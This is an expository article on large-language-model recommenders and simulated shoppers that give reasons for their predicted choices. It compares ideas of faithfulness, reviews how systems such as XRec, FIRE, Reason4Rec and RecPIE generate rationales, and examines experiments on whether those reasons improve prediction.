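# Language-model recommenders and simulated users that give reasons for the choices they predict

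## What a predicted choice and its stated reason are

A recommender system predicts which products, films, places or articles a person will choose, and shows the most likely ones first. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built large language models into these systems. A language model can recommend a hotel and add a sentence on why the guest would like it. Researchers also prompt language models to simulate people, for example by clicking through an online shop or filling in a survey as a given customer might. Both uses produce a predicted choice and a reason for it, usually called a rationale. The rationale is harder to check than the choice, which can be compared with sales records, partly because it is often unclear whether the rationale is meant to describe the person who chose or the model that predicted the choice.

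### Recommenders and simulated users

A recommender takes in a record of what a person did before and puts out a ranked list. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, write the standard version as a function. For person i, candidate item j and context z (the time and the location, say), the system computes a score

ŷ(i, j, z) = f(xᵢ, xⱼ, xᵢⱼ, {history of i}, z)

where xᵢ and xⱼ describe the person and the item, and xᵢⱼ describes how the two have interacted. The system scores every candidate this way and sorts them from highest to lowest. In their study the items are places on Google Maps and the score is a predicted star rating. In a shop it could be the chance of a purchase.

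*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), explains that traditional recommenders represent people and items only as ID numbers. They learn to treat two items as similar when many of the same people bought both. Such a system needs data from many shopping baskets to connect oranges with orange juice, whereas a language model makes the connection from the words. The language model can rank the candidates itself, reading them and the user's history as text, or it can turn descriptions and reviews into better inputs for a conventional ranker. In other systems, the language model only explains a ranking that another model has already produced. Such an explanation is post hoc, so it cannot have influenced the ranking, though it may still describe it correctly.

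A simulated user is a language model that acts or answers as a particular person, or kind of person, would. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) defines the task as predicting a user's next behaviour from a profile, a history and the current situation. As defined, the task closely resembles a recommender's, but the output is a click, a search or a reply to customer service instead of a ranked list. *OPeRA* (2025), a dataset of online shopping behaviour, includes a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a real user shopping on Amazon, and it defines a rationale as the user's reason for taking an action. *Shop-R1* (2025), a method for training simulated shoppers, has the model produce a rationale and an action together at every step.

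Researchers score predictions of both kinds on held-out data, meaning recorded choices that they kept from the model during training. Wang, Li and Chen, for instance, trained on 80% of their data and tested on the other 20%. Three measures come up repeatedly:

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the predicted and the actual value, so lower is better.
- AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a randomly picked positive case above a randomly picked negative one, with 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfection.
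- NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives each relevant item in a ranked list less credit the lower it stands, then divides the total by what the best possible order would have earned.

If the shopper buys exactly one item, a list with that item in first place has an NDCG of 1, and a list with it in third place has 0.5. The best of the 22 systems that Wang, Li and Chen compared reached an AUC of 0.66, so it put a place the person liked above one the person did not like about two times in three. All three measures depend only on the choice, not on the rationale.

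### A sunscreen and its reasons

In an invented case, a shopper has bought four skincare products from an online shop, all at full price and all with "natural" on the label. This week she is short of money, and she buys a sunscreen because it is 30% off. She would not have bought it at full price. The shop's recommender had put the sunscreen at the top of her list because it was the month's best seller. With ordinary sales figures, it would have ranked fortieth. Under the picture, a language model had written, "You'll like this because you prefer natural ingredients."

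The prediction was correct and gets full marks on every measure above. But the shopper made the choice because of the discount, while the model predicted it from the sales figures, and neither factor appears in the rationale.

A driver is a factor that, had it been different, would have changed the outcome. Without the discount, she would not have bought the sunscreen, so the discount is a driver of her choice. Without the high sales, the sunscreen would have ranked lower, so popularity is a driver of the prediction. If she would also have bought a sunscreen full of synthetic ingredients, and it would have ranked just as high, then natural ingredients drove neither the choice nor the prediction, even though she likes them. The model got the right answer from a different driver because discounts raise sales, so the sales figures partly reflect the discount. One weakness of this definition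 is that if a friend's advice would also have been enough to make her buy, removing the discount alone changes nothing, and a test that changes one factor at a time will miss the discount's role.

A rationale can have four distinct properties. Model-side faithfulness is the degree to which it names what drove the model's prediction. User-side faithfulness is the degree to which it names what drove the person's choice. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader, whether or not it is true. Predictive usefulness is how much it improves a model's predictions when someone adds it to the model's input. Four captions for the same sunscreen show that each property can occur without the others.

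| Caption | Model-side faithful | User-side faithful | Plausible | Predictively useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You prefer natural ingredients" | no | no | yes | no |
| "This is our best seller" | yes | no | no | no |
| "It is 30% off" | no | yes | no | no |
| "You usually shop after midnight" | no | no | no | yes |

The first caption convinces a reader who can see the shopper's history, since it fits all four earlier products. It adds nothing to later predictions because the model already has those labels. The second caption describes the ranking accurately, but it repeats a number the model already uses and sounds like filler as a reason for this shopper. The third caption is true of her, but it looks wrong to anyone who has noticed that she always pays full price. It also doesn't help predict what she will buy next month, because she will be paying full price again.

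Suppose the language model that wrote the midnight caption had access to the time of day, the ranking model did not, and people who shop at night tend to buy different things. Feeding the caption back to the ranking model then improves later predictions, even though the hour affected neither the purchase nor the original ranking and is not a plausible reason to buy sunscreen. Once the caption is an input, it may well influence the next prediction. A rationale can therefore become part of how the model works because it is useful, without accurately describing how the model worked before.

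Wang, Li and Chen draw the same distinctions. They argue that a reason that captures how people really choose should both predict well and be true of the person, but they acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of this. The midnight caption is an example of how the two properties can differ, since anything that correlates with behaviour can be useful for prediction, whether or not it is true of the person.

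A model can make a wrong prediction and still explain it faithfully, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If the shopper had ignored the sunscreen, "best seller" would still have been the true reason it topped her list. The position paper treats convincing explanations that hide what led the model to its prediction as a greater concern, because readers who find an explanation persuasive are less likely to notice that the prediction is wrong.

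### Why purchase records leave the reason open

More data would help less than one might expect in determining which stated reason is true, because the same purchase fits many reasons and a language model can write any of them. Wang, Li and Chen gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a customer's purchase history of apples, oranges, pears and watermelon. Given that she had bought orange juice, the model wrote that she regularly buys fruit, including oranges; given that she had not, it wrote that she may prefer whole fruit to processed juice. Both explanations are reasonable and rest on the same four items. They also had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, explain a single recommended place from a single history, and got several different plausible explanations, with nothing in the history to show which was true.

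*Shop-R1* states that online shops' logs do not contain shoppers' intentions, and that nobody can reliably reconstruct them from clicks. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same worry in *The Inversion Problem* with an imaginary "smart" pantry that is supposed to learn what its owner likes by tracking what the owner eats, although people can eat things for reasons other than liking them. *The Inversion Problem* argues that recommenders have the same trouble, because they predict clicks as a way to find preferences, and people can click mindlessly.

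The record shows that the shopper bought the sunscreen at 30% off, but not whether the shopper would have bought it at full price that evening. If prices vary from week to week, and especially if the shop varies them at random, an analyst can estimate how much discounts affect purchases on average. That average doesn't show whether the discount caused this particular purchase.

What she wanted is also missing, and even a complete record would not reveal it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two unknowns. The reward function R scores how much the person wants each outcome. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, habits and mistakes. The result is a policy π = p(R), which lists what the person does in every situation. An observer who knows π exactly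 can predict every action but still cannot work out R, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner simply produces π regardless of what the person wants.

At least three accounts fit all the shopper's behaviour. She may want exactly what she buys and be good at getting it. She may want the opposite of what she buys and fail every time. Or she may want nothing and act out of habit. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest account, but the paper's main result is that this does not work either. The absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, while the sensible one is more complicated because it includes particular human biases. This result depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and the paper acknowledges that there is no settled definition of one. No one believes that the shopper fails every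 time, because observers already hold an assumption about people that rules it out.

The theorem is about wants, and it leaves open the possibility of learning a person's drivers. A complete policy would show whether the discount mattered, because it would include what the shopper does at full price. But no shop has a complete policy for anyone. To find a person's drivers, a researcher has to change the person's situation or ask them, and people are unreliable about their own reasons. The model is easier to study because a researcher can change its inputs and rerun it as often as needed.

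### What published work calls faithfulness

Researchers who study language models in general mostly use "faithful" to describe an explanation's relation to the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's internal decision-making, and a plausible one as one that seems logical to its audience, accurate or not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies for faithfulness, which are based on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

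Work on recommenders uses "faithfulness" more loosely, and some tests of it have little to do with anything that drives a choice. *HELM* (Mehta, 2026), a framework for evaluating language-model recommenders, defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the rationale for the recommendation without hallucination. But its automatic score is the fraction of claims that can be verified by looking up the item's attributes in a database, which tests factual accuracy. If the sunscreen's entry lists plant-based ingredients, the natural-ingredients caption gets a perfect score. The true reason, that week's price, might score zero if the database has no field for it.

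Mehta also had experts rate faithfulness on a five-point scale, and their ratings did not track the results of the database check. GPT-4 got the highest rating of the four systems, 4.02, with 81.7% accuracy on the check, while a conventional recommender that filled in fixed templates got 3.78 with 97.1%. Neither the ratings nor the accuracy figures measure whether an explanation gives the factors that drove the prediction. Experts cannot see those factors by reading an explanation, so their rating is probably closest to a measure of plausibility.

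*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) accurately describes what it measures as factual consistency. Across six recommenders, the generated explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, but the evidence supported only 4% to 33% of their individual statements. An explanation can therefore closely resemble a good one and still be mostly unsupported. Neither measure tests whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation.

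*FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithfulness" in two senses. It first defines the word as grounding in the model's actual decision logic. Its system fits that definition, because it works out which inputs counted most towards a prediction and has a language model write the explanation from those. Later, in a list of desirable properties, the paper uses the word for a much weaker requirement, that the explanation's tone match the predicted rating. If the predicted rating were high, any positive sentence about the sunscreen would meet this requirement. The paper rightly criticizes the common practice of training systems to explain by imitating customer reviews. A review gives a customer's opinion of the product, which is no evidence of why the system recommended it.

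*Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang and Liu, 2026) judges an explanation by whether the features it cites fit the user's preferences. An explanation fails if it cites a feature that is absent from the person's history and scores below a threshold on an estimate of their tastes, which is needed because true preferences are unobservable. This is closer to user-side faithfulness but not the same, because a feature can suit a person's tastes without having played any part in the purchase. The natural-ingredients caption passes this test. The paper gives "It's a popular movie" as an example of a generic, failed explanation, so the one caption that describes the model accurately would fail.

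Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. Wang, Li and Chen mention that some researchers call user-side faithfulness "plausibility", which conflates the true reason with the convincing one. Wang, Cui and colleagues list a metric under which an explanation is faithful if every link it cites exists in a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts. They conclude that current metrics for explanations largely measure whether the text is plausible and offer little evidence about what caused the recommendation.

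Simulated users are often called faithful without regard to the reasons given for their choices. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 human participants and calls a simulation faithful when it behaves and gives feedback as real users do. By that standard, a simulated shopper who buys the sunscreen whenever real shoppers would is faithful, whatever reason the model gives.

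## How the systems are made to give reasons

A system's design limits the reasons it can give, through both the text its language model was trained on and whether it writes the reason before or after it picks a product. A model trained on customer reviews will write something like a review, regardless of what determined the ranking.

### Explaining a finished ranking

The simplest design keeps an existing recommender unchanged and adds a language model to explain its output. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe one such system, LLMXRec, in *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendations*. They first train a conventional recommender on records of who watched, read or bought what, and it picks one item for each person. For films, they then give a language model, Meta's LLaMA, the customer's age, gender and occupation, the titles and categories of films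 the customer has watched, and the title and category of the chosen film. They ask it for reasons "why the customer needs to watch this movie".

The recommender passes only the identity of the chosen item to the explainer, without a score or a list of runners-up, and the explainer works from different information. Luo and colleagues trained their recommenders only on interaction records, so an explanation that a comedy suits a student in her twenties cites an age and an occupation that the recommender never received. The explanation might still be roughly right if the recommender matched her with people who share her tastes and happen to be students, but the design includes no way to check this.

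Luo and colleagues then trained LLaMA further (fine-tuned it) on explanations that human annotators had vetted as accurate, reasonable and not redundant. Annotators can judge whether an explanation suits the film and the customer, but they cannot tell why the recommender picked the film. Human raters then scored how reasonable, attractive and redundant the model's explanations were, and a second language model learned to pick the better of two explanations. These evaluations mostly test whether the explanations are plausible. Because the explainer is separate from the recommender, it works with any recommender and cannot make its predictions worse, but it cannot improve them either.

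Ma, Ren and Huang (2024), in *XRec*, gave the explainer more to work with. Their recommender is a graph neural network, which learns from the web of links between users and items. It represents each user u and item i as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores the pair by multiplying the two lists together:

ŷᵤᵢ = eᵤ · eᵢ

XRec uses a small adapter to convert the user and item embeddings to the language model's format, then inserts them at the input and again at every layer. It also gives the model short written profiles and an instruction to explain, within 50 words, why the user would interact with the item.

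An explainer that has the embeddings could in principle describe what produced the score, but XRec is not trained to do so. Ma and colleagues froze the language model and adjusted only the adapter, so that the output came closer to a target explanation. They made each target by having a language model condense the user's own review of the item, which the user wrote without knowing anything about the embeddings. Every training pair needs a review, so the items are ones that users chose, whether or not the graph network would have recommended them. *XRec* presents its explanations as insight into both the recommender and users' behaviour, but the language model is prompted only about the user.

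Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, classify XRec as post hoc. When they reran it, XRec produced personalised explanations but did not beat every older system on every measure. Most of those measures compare the explanation with the target text, so an explanation could score well by matching what the reviewer liked and still misdescribe the ranking.

Researchers still build systems with a separate explainer. In *The Oracle and The Prism* (2025), a small explainer learns to copy the explanations of a larger "teacher" model. The paper describes XRec, by contrast, as learning to recommend and explain jointly, although XRec's explanation training never changes the graph network. The paper also calls the teacher's explanations faithful. Copying can pass on faithfulness only if the teacher's explanations are already faithful, which the copying does not test.

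### Reviews as target explanations

XRec's reliance on reviews is common. Rating datasets usually include reviews, which give researchers a lot of text about why people liked or disliked things. Many systems therefore learn to explain a recommendation by writing the review the customer might have written.

The reasons these systems give can be odd. Sani and colleagues collected outputs from six such systems. One gave "the pool is nice" as its explanation for a hotel, and another produced a sentence about probably not coming back. Some systems also repeat themselves a lot. On hotel data, only 5% of one system's sentences were unique, compared with 98% in the human reviews.

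The timing of reviews is a deeper problem than their style. Wang, Li and Chen note that a review describes the experience after a visit, not the reasoning that led to it. The sunscreen shopper might write that the lotion doesn't sting her eyes, but she discovered that a week after paying, so it can't have been why she bought it or part of the recommender's data when it ranked the sunscreen. Ma and colleagues condensed their reviews because reviews are subjective and often leave intentions implicit. Condensing can make a stated reason clearer, but it can't show that she bought the sunscreen for the discount if she never mentions it.

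Sani and colleagues' own system, FIRE, uses reviews as data about users and items, and takes its explanations from the predictor. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads past reviews and extracts what each user needs (variety in dining, say) and what each item offers. FIRE then groups similar phrases into clusters.
2. For every cluster, FIRE records how often it appears in a user's or item's reviews and the sum of the ratings that accompanied it. These numbers are the predictor's only inputs.
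3. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, predicts whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative. SHAP, a technique from game theory, then divides the credit for that prediction among the inputs.
4. A second prompt gives a language model the names of the most influential clusters and the predicted opinion, and the model writes the explanation.

FIRE's explanation is post hoc, like LLMXRec's, but it starts from evidence about what the predictor used. Its weak point is the last step, where the language model could present a drawback as an attraction if it isn't told whether each cluster counted for or against the hotel. FIRE selects clusters by the absolute size of their effect, so a cluster that counted against a hotel can be included. The published algorithm passes on the cluster descriptions and the overall prediction, but doesn't mention the direction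 of each effect.

The prompt also tells the language model to link a user's need to a feature of the item. Sani and colleagues count it as a failure when an explanation mentions no feature of the item because all the influential clusters concerned the user. But that explanation may be accurate if the predictor relied mostly on the user's habits. They also evaluate explanations partly by checking whether the need and feature in each one match those in the customer's actual review. On hotel data, FIRE matched the need 56% of the time and the feature 24%. A match is evidence that the explanation fits what the customer later wrote, but it doesn't show what drove the prediction.

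### Writing the reason before the choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the model writes its reason before naming an item, the reason becomes part of the input to the choice. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes systems that present a model's thought process as the explanation. According to the survey, the main difficulty is constructing correct explanations to compare the thought process with.

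To create training examples, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, gave a language model such as GPT-4o a user's purchase history and the item the user bought next, and asked it to explain why the purchase fits the history. The model also flagged explanations that did not make sense, and Park and colleagues removed those cases. They then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 3, on the remaining examples. Gemma is given only the history, and it writes a rationale between two markers before naming the item.

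GPT-4o wrote the training rationales already knowing what had been purchased, so they could not have influenced those purchases. Gemma learned to write rationales by imitating them, but in use it writes its rationale before its recommendation, so the rationale can influence what it recommends. Park and colleagues report that Gemma recommends more accurately when it writes rationales.

The filter also shapes what Gemma learns. If the sunscreen shopper had bought a garden hose for a neighbour, GPT-4o might find no sensible link to her four skincare products, and the filter would drop the example. The sunscreen would stay in, probably with natural ingredients as the reason, because that explanation fits her other purchases. So the filter can remove purchases that are hard to explain while keeping plausible explanations that are false. GPT-4o also knew which item she bought when it wrote the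 rationale, so it may describe the item so closely that little remains to choose. A model that imitates such rationales could settle on an item while writing the rationale and then repeat that choice as its prediction. The rationale would still affect the output, but mainly because it already identifies the item.

*Reason4Rec* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also generates the reason before the rating, but uses the user's own words to choose which reasons to train on. Its three parts are all based on the same Llama 3 model, fine-tuned differently. A summariser turns past reviews into lists of likes, dislikes and preferences. A reasoner compares the user's lists with lists drawn from other users' reviews of the new item, and writes a paragraph on whether the user will like it. A predictor uses that paragraph, the lists and past ratings to predict a rating from 1 to 5.

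To produce training data for the reasoner, Fang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a reason without telling it how the user had rated the item. If the reason failed their filter, they asked again, giving the true rating as a hint and telling ChatGPT not to mention it. Some of the training reasons were therefore written to fit a known rating, although their wording doesn't show it.

The filter is a separate model that predicts ratings from text. It predicts the rating once from the user's actual review and once from the candidate reason, then compares the errors:

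s = |r − r_reason| − |r − r_review|

Each candidate reason gets a score, s, which is the error of the rating predicted from the reason minus the error of the rating predicted from the review. The candidate passes if s is below a small threshold, which is 0.1 for music. Suppose a listener gave an album 5 stars, and the predicted rating is 4.8 from the review and 4.75 from the candidate reason. Then s is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, and the reason passes.

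The listener may have praised the lyrics while ChatGPT praised the melody. Both texts predict a high rating, so the filter would not reject the mismatch. Fang and colleagues argue that reasons closer to the review predict ratings better. On music data, GPT-4o scored reasons that led to correct predictions 86.75 out of 100 for similarity to the review, against 79.20 for reasons that led to wrong ones. But part of that gap could come from tone, since a reason that praises an album will resemble a favourable review more than a critical reason will. Unlike in Park and colleagues' design, the training signal comes from something the user wrote, but the filter checks only whether the generated reason predicts the same rating.

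### Reasoning for logged actions

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied simulated shoppers using ShopCART, a dataset they built from 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions containing 230,965 actions. The logs show the pages people saw and what they clicked or typed, but not what they were thinking. So Lu and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet each page and the action that followed, and asked it to explain the shopper's decision. They included recordings of real customers thinking aloud while shopping as examples to imitate.

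In one example from the paper, a shopper looking at a list of clothes clicks the filter for four stars and up. The reason given is that the shopper wants something comfortable and is therefore looking for high ratings. The click is decent evidence that the shopper is interested in ratings. The shopper may also want comfort, but neither the click nor the page description provides evidence of that.

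Lu and colleagues write that the reasoning is "not intended to replicate the actual human thought process", and that its purpose is to improve predictions. They distinguish accuracy-oriented reasoning, which is good if it leads to correct predictions, from cognition-oriented reasoning, which is good if it describes what the person thought. Their own work is accuracy-oriented. For simulated interviews, where the reasons themselves matter, they recommend training on real think-aloud recordings. Elsewhere, they present their accuracy gains as evidence for modelling why people act as well as what they do, but the gains show only that the added text helps a model predict.

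The fine-tuned simulator writes its reasoning before each action, so the reasoning can affect the action. Its input also includes reasoning that Claude made up for the shopper's earlier actions in the session. When it predicts the tenth action, it has nine of these explanations in its input.

The input also rules out some true reasons. Claude and the simulators receive a simplified text version of each web page, without the pictures. If a shopper clicked on a shirt because it looked good in the photograph, the models have no photograph to refer to. Lu and colleagues say this limits accuracy, but it limits the reasons at least as much. A simulator can still predict the correct action from the product's title or position, but its reason will have to come from the text.

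### Rewarding explanations that improve predictions

Wang, Li and Chen dispense with target explanations altogether. Their system, RecPIE, rewards a language model for writing text that leads to accurate predictions. For one customer and one place on Google Maps, it works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, receives the customer's past visits, the name of the place, and a soft prompt, which is a list of numbers that stands in for words.
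2. It writes a positive explanation of why the place would be a good recommendation for this customer, and a negative explanation of why it would not. Each is at most two sentences long.
3. DistilBERT, a smaller language model, turns the two explanations into embeddings.
4. A neural network combines these with embeddings of the customer, the place and the visit history, and predicts a rating ŷ.
5. RecPIE compares ŷ with the customer's real rating y and gives both explanations the same usefulness reward, R = 1 / (1 + |ŷ − y|).
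6. A reinforcement-learning method called PPO adjusts Llama so that it becomes more likely to write explanations that earn high rewards. PPO limits the size of each change, which keeps training stable.

During these updates, the neural network stays fixed. Then Llama stays fixed while the network learns to predict better from the explanations and its other inputs. RecPIE alternates between these two steps until neither model changes much, so the predictions and explanations influence each other.

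The soft prompt connects the recommender network to Llama. Each customer has their own soft prompt, a list of numbers that the network also uses as its embedding of that customer. The network learns these numbers from everyone's ratings, so they can include information missing from the customer's own history, such as what people with similar tastes enjoyed. LLMXRec's explainer has no such link to the recommender. But the soft prompt is not readable text, and nothing ensures that Llama's explanations state the information it contains.

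A system that writes both a positive and a negative explanation avoids committing to an answer in advance. In one example, the candidate place is a coffee shop, and the customer has visited a patisserie, a tea shop and a barbecue restaurant, among others. The positive explanation is that the customer likes independent places with a sociable atmosphere. The negative one is that someone who likes a polished patisserie might find the coffee shop noisy and chaotic. The network gave the positive text an attention weight of 0.92 and the negative text 0.11, then predicted a rating of 4.83 stars, and the customer gave 5. Attention weights show how the network mixed its inputs, but removing a text and checking whether the prediction changes gives stronger evidence of that text's influence.

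On a five-star scale, a perfect prediction earns a reward of 1, an error of half a star earns 0.67, and an error of one star earns 0.5. The formula measures only how accurate the prediction is, although Wang, Li and Chen describe the reward as measuring how much the explanations improve the prediction. If a customer gives everything five stars, the network can predict their ratings without help, so almost any explanation will earn close to the full reward. The reward is also always positive, so a useless explanation is reinforced less rather than penalized. And because the two explanations share a reward, a poor negative one can benefit from a good positive one. A high reward in a single case is therefore little evidence that the explanation helped. Over many examples, more useful text should still be favored, since explanations for the same customer and place compete with each other.

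The reward also doesn't measure whether a reason is true, so the earlier caption about shopping after midnight could score well. Wang, Li and Chen suggest, only as a possible mechanism, that training for usefulness might still favour true reasons. People's tastes and circumstances keep changing, so a recommender constantly meets situations unlike its training data, where a false reason is more likely to fail. This helps rule out accidental patterns, which tend not to last, but is less effective against a stable correlate, such as a shopping hour that goes with a certain kind of job year after year.

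### Simulated users that receive the answer

Some simulated users have the correct item in their prompt from the start. *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test TAIRA, a recommender that responds to requests in ordinary language. The target is the last item in a real user's history, and a language model writes a request based on the user's profile and information about that item. TAIRA answers with lists of ten products, and the simulated user grades them.

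The simulated user's prompt includes the request and the target, which is labeled as a sample product. The simulated user gives 2 points to a product identical to the target, 1 to any other suitable product that matches the user's preferences, 0.5 to a suitable one that doesn't match them, and 0 to an unsuitable one. The prompt also requires the model to state its reason before giving the scores.

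The reason comes before the score, but it can hardly affect the target's score, because the instructions assign 2 points whenever the target is in the list. Other products have no fixed score, so the reason could affect theirs, but the model still scores them with the answer in its input.

The request makes this more circular. If the sunscreen were the target, a language model might read its product description and write a request for a natural sunscreen. The simulated shopper would then approve of the sunscreen because it is natural. That reason comes from the product description, by way of the request, and would be the same if the real customer had cared only about the discount. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a gap between simulated and real users, but defend simulation as a cheap and reasonably reliable way to evaluate recommendations. Such a test can compare how well two recommenders find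 a known item, but the reasons it produces justify that item and are not evidence of why the real customer chose it.

### What the design can establish

| System | Source of the reasons | When it writes the reason | Can the reason affect the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMXRec, by Luo and colleagues | Training on explanations that annotators vetted | After the ranking | No |
| XRec, by Ma and colleagues | Training on condensed customer reviews | Separately from the ranking | No |
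| FIRE, by Sani and colleagues | A prompt listing the predictor's main inputs | After the prediction | No |
| Rationale-first recommender, by Park and colleagues | Training on a language model's explanations of known purchases | Before the item | Yes |
| Reason4Rec, by Fang and colleagues | Training on ChatGPT's reasons, filtered with the help of reviews | Before the rating | Yes |
| ShopCART simulator, by Lu and colleagues | Training on Claude's explanations of known actions | Before the action | Yes |
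| RecPIE, by Wang, Li and Chen | Reward for accurate predictions | Before the rating | Yes |
| TAIRA's simulated user, by Yu and colleagues | A prompt that includes the target item | Before the scores | Hardly, for the target item |

A "no" in the last column means the rationale could not have influenced the prediction, though it may still be accurate. A "yes" means only that it could have, because a model can receive a text and not use it. Reason4Rec's predictor, for example, also receives the lists and past ratings that the reasoner worked from, so it might reach the same rating without the reasoner's paragraph. Testing whether the rationale had an influence requires removing or changing it and rerunning the model.

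Even a rationale that passes such an experiment may not be the person's reason. Suppose a recommender writes that a shopper prefers natural ingredients and picks a sunscreen because of that sentence, and would have picked something else if the sentence were different. If she actually bought the sunscreen because it was 30% off, the rationale affected the prediction but wasn't her reason. Writing the reason first changes how the model reaches its prediction but adds no information about the shopper. In all eight designs, the closest thing to a record of a person's reasons is either a review written after the purchase or a think-aloud recording of a different customer.

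## Experiments on whether reasons improve prediction

Researchers can test whether a model predicts choices better when it writes a reason first. They usually compare a version of the system that writes reasons with one that doesn't, using held-out choices. Across five studies, reasons mostly improve accuracy a little, occasionally improve it a lot, and sometimes lower it. Several of the researchers take a gain in accuracy as a sign that the reasons are good. That may be right, but a reason can also improve a prediction in ways unrelated to why the person made the choice.

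### Simulated shoppers

Lu and colleagues tested their simulated shoppers on the ShopCART data. For each action after the first in a held-out session, the model received everything the shopper had seen and done so far and had to produce the next action exactly, down to the button clicked or the words typed into the search box. A second measure covered only the last step, where the shopper either buys or closes the window. Only about 14% of sessions end in a purchase, so a model that always predicted leaving would be right most of the time. For this step, Lu and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if most of the predicted purchases are real and the model finds most of the real ones.

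DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, was the best prompted model, predicting 11.86% of next actions correctly. Prompted models bought too readily and seldom revised a search, whereas real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, reached 16.67% after fine-tuning on recorded clicks without reasons, 4.8 points above DeepSeek-R1. Adding Claude's synthetic reasoning traces raised its accuracy by another 0.6 points, to 17.26%. The reasons improved predictions of the session's outcome more, raising the F1 score from 26.92% to 33.86%.

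The effect varied a great deal between the six models that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned:

| Model | Next action, without reasons | Next action, with reasons | Outcome F1, without reasons | Outcome F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.53% | 11.88% | 22.88% | 28.52% |
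| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.03% | 16.06% | 5.67% | 27.69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.13% | 7.53% | 10.44% | 15.08% |

Adding reasons raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on next actions by more than six points, ten times the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, while two other models got worse. The largest gains went to models that had done oddly badly without reasons. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at less than half the accuracy of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. With starting points this erratic, part of a gain may just be recovery from a training run that went wrong. Lu and colleagues give one figure per model, with no spread across repeated runs, and their significance tests compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones, not models trained with and without reasons. The rise in F1 is harder to dismiss because it appears in all six models.

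The cause of the rise is less clear. The ablation (a rerun with one component removed) took the reasons out of both training and testing, so the version without reasons never learned from Claude's text, had no explanations of the shopper's earlier actions in its input, and wrote nothing before acting. Any of these differences could have contributed. Lu and colleagues note that they can't easily ask the reasoning-trained model for an action alone, because it writes the reason and the action in separate turns.

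The explanations of earlier actions could reveal what the shopper did later. The published prompt describes the input as a customer's shopping journey and requests a rationale for every action in it. If Claude saw a whole session at once, its reason for an early click could hint that the shopper was about to buy, and that hint would be in the simulator's input. Such a leak would help most with predicting the session's outcome, where the gains are largest and most consistent. The paper's description of the method mentions only the page and the corresponding action, so the leak may not have happened. Having Claude write each reason without access to later actions would settle whether a leak contributed to the gains.

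Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on OPeRA, a smaller shopping dataset with 692 sessions from 51 people. With reasons, Qwen2.5-7B's score on next actions rose from 32.04% to 35.14%, and its F1 rose from 71.38% to 75.85%. Scores therefore improved on both datasets, but the design was the same, so the repeat can't show which of the three changes produced the improvement.

### Ratings and purchases

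Wang, Li and Chen came closer to isolating the effect of the explanations. They replaced RecPIE's trained explanations, one for and one against visiting a place, with substitutes. They then measured the root mean squared error in predicting Google Maps ratings, which is like the mean absolute error but gives large mistakes more weight. They ran each version ten times.

| What replaces the trained explanations | Error (lower is better) |
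|---|---|
| Explanations from Llama without reward training | 0.3098 |
| One explanation, for or against | 0.3088 |
| Free parameters, with no text | 0.3075 |
| A list of the place's relevant properties | 0.3044 |
| A summary of the customer's history | 0.3008 |
| Nothing (the full system) | 0.2976 |

The free parameters are adjustable numbers that take up the same space as the explanations, so they measure how well the network predicts with extra capacity but no words. The error is 0.3075 with the free parameters, 0.2976 with the trained explanations and 0.3008 with the summary alone. The explanations therefore reduce the error by 0.0099, and the summary reduces it by 0.0067, about two thirds as much. The prompt for the summary is about what the customer likes and dislikes, and doesn't name the place whose rating the network predicts. Text that could not be a reason for going there can therefore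 provide about two thirds of the gain.

The remaining third is probably not noise, since it is about three times the standard deviation between runs (0.0011). But the first two rows show that adding reasons is not enough to improve prediction. Explanations from Llama without reward training did slightly worse than no text. So did the version closest to an ordinary rationale, in which the model decides whether the customer would like the place and gives a single explanation.

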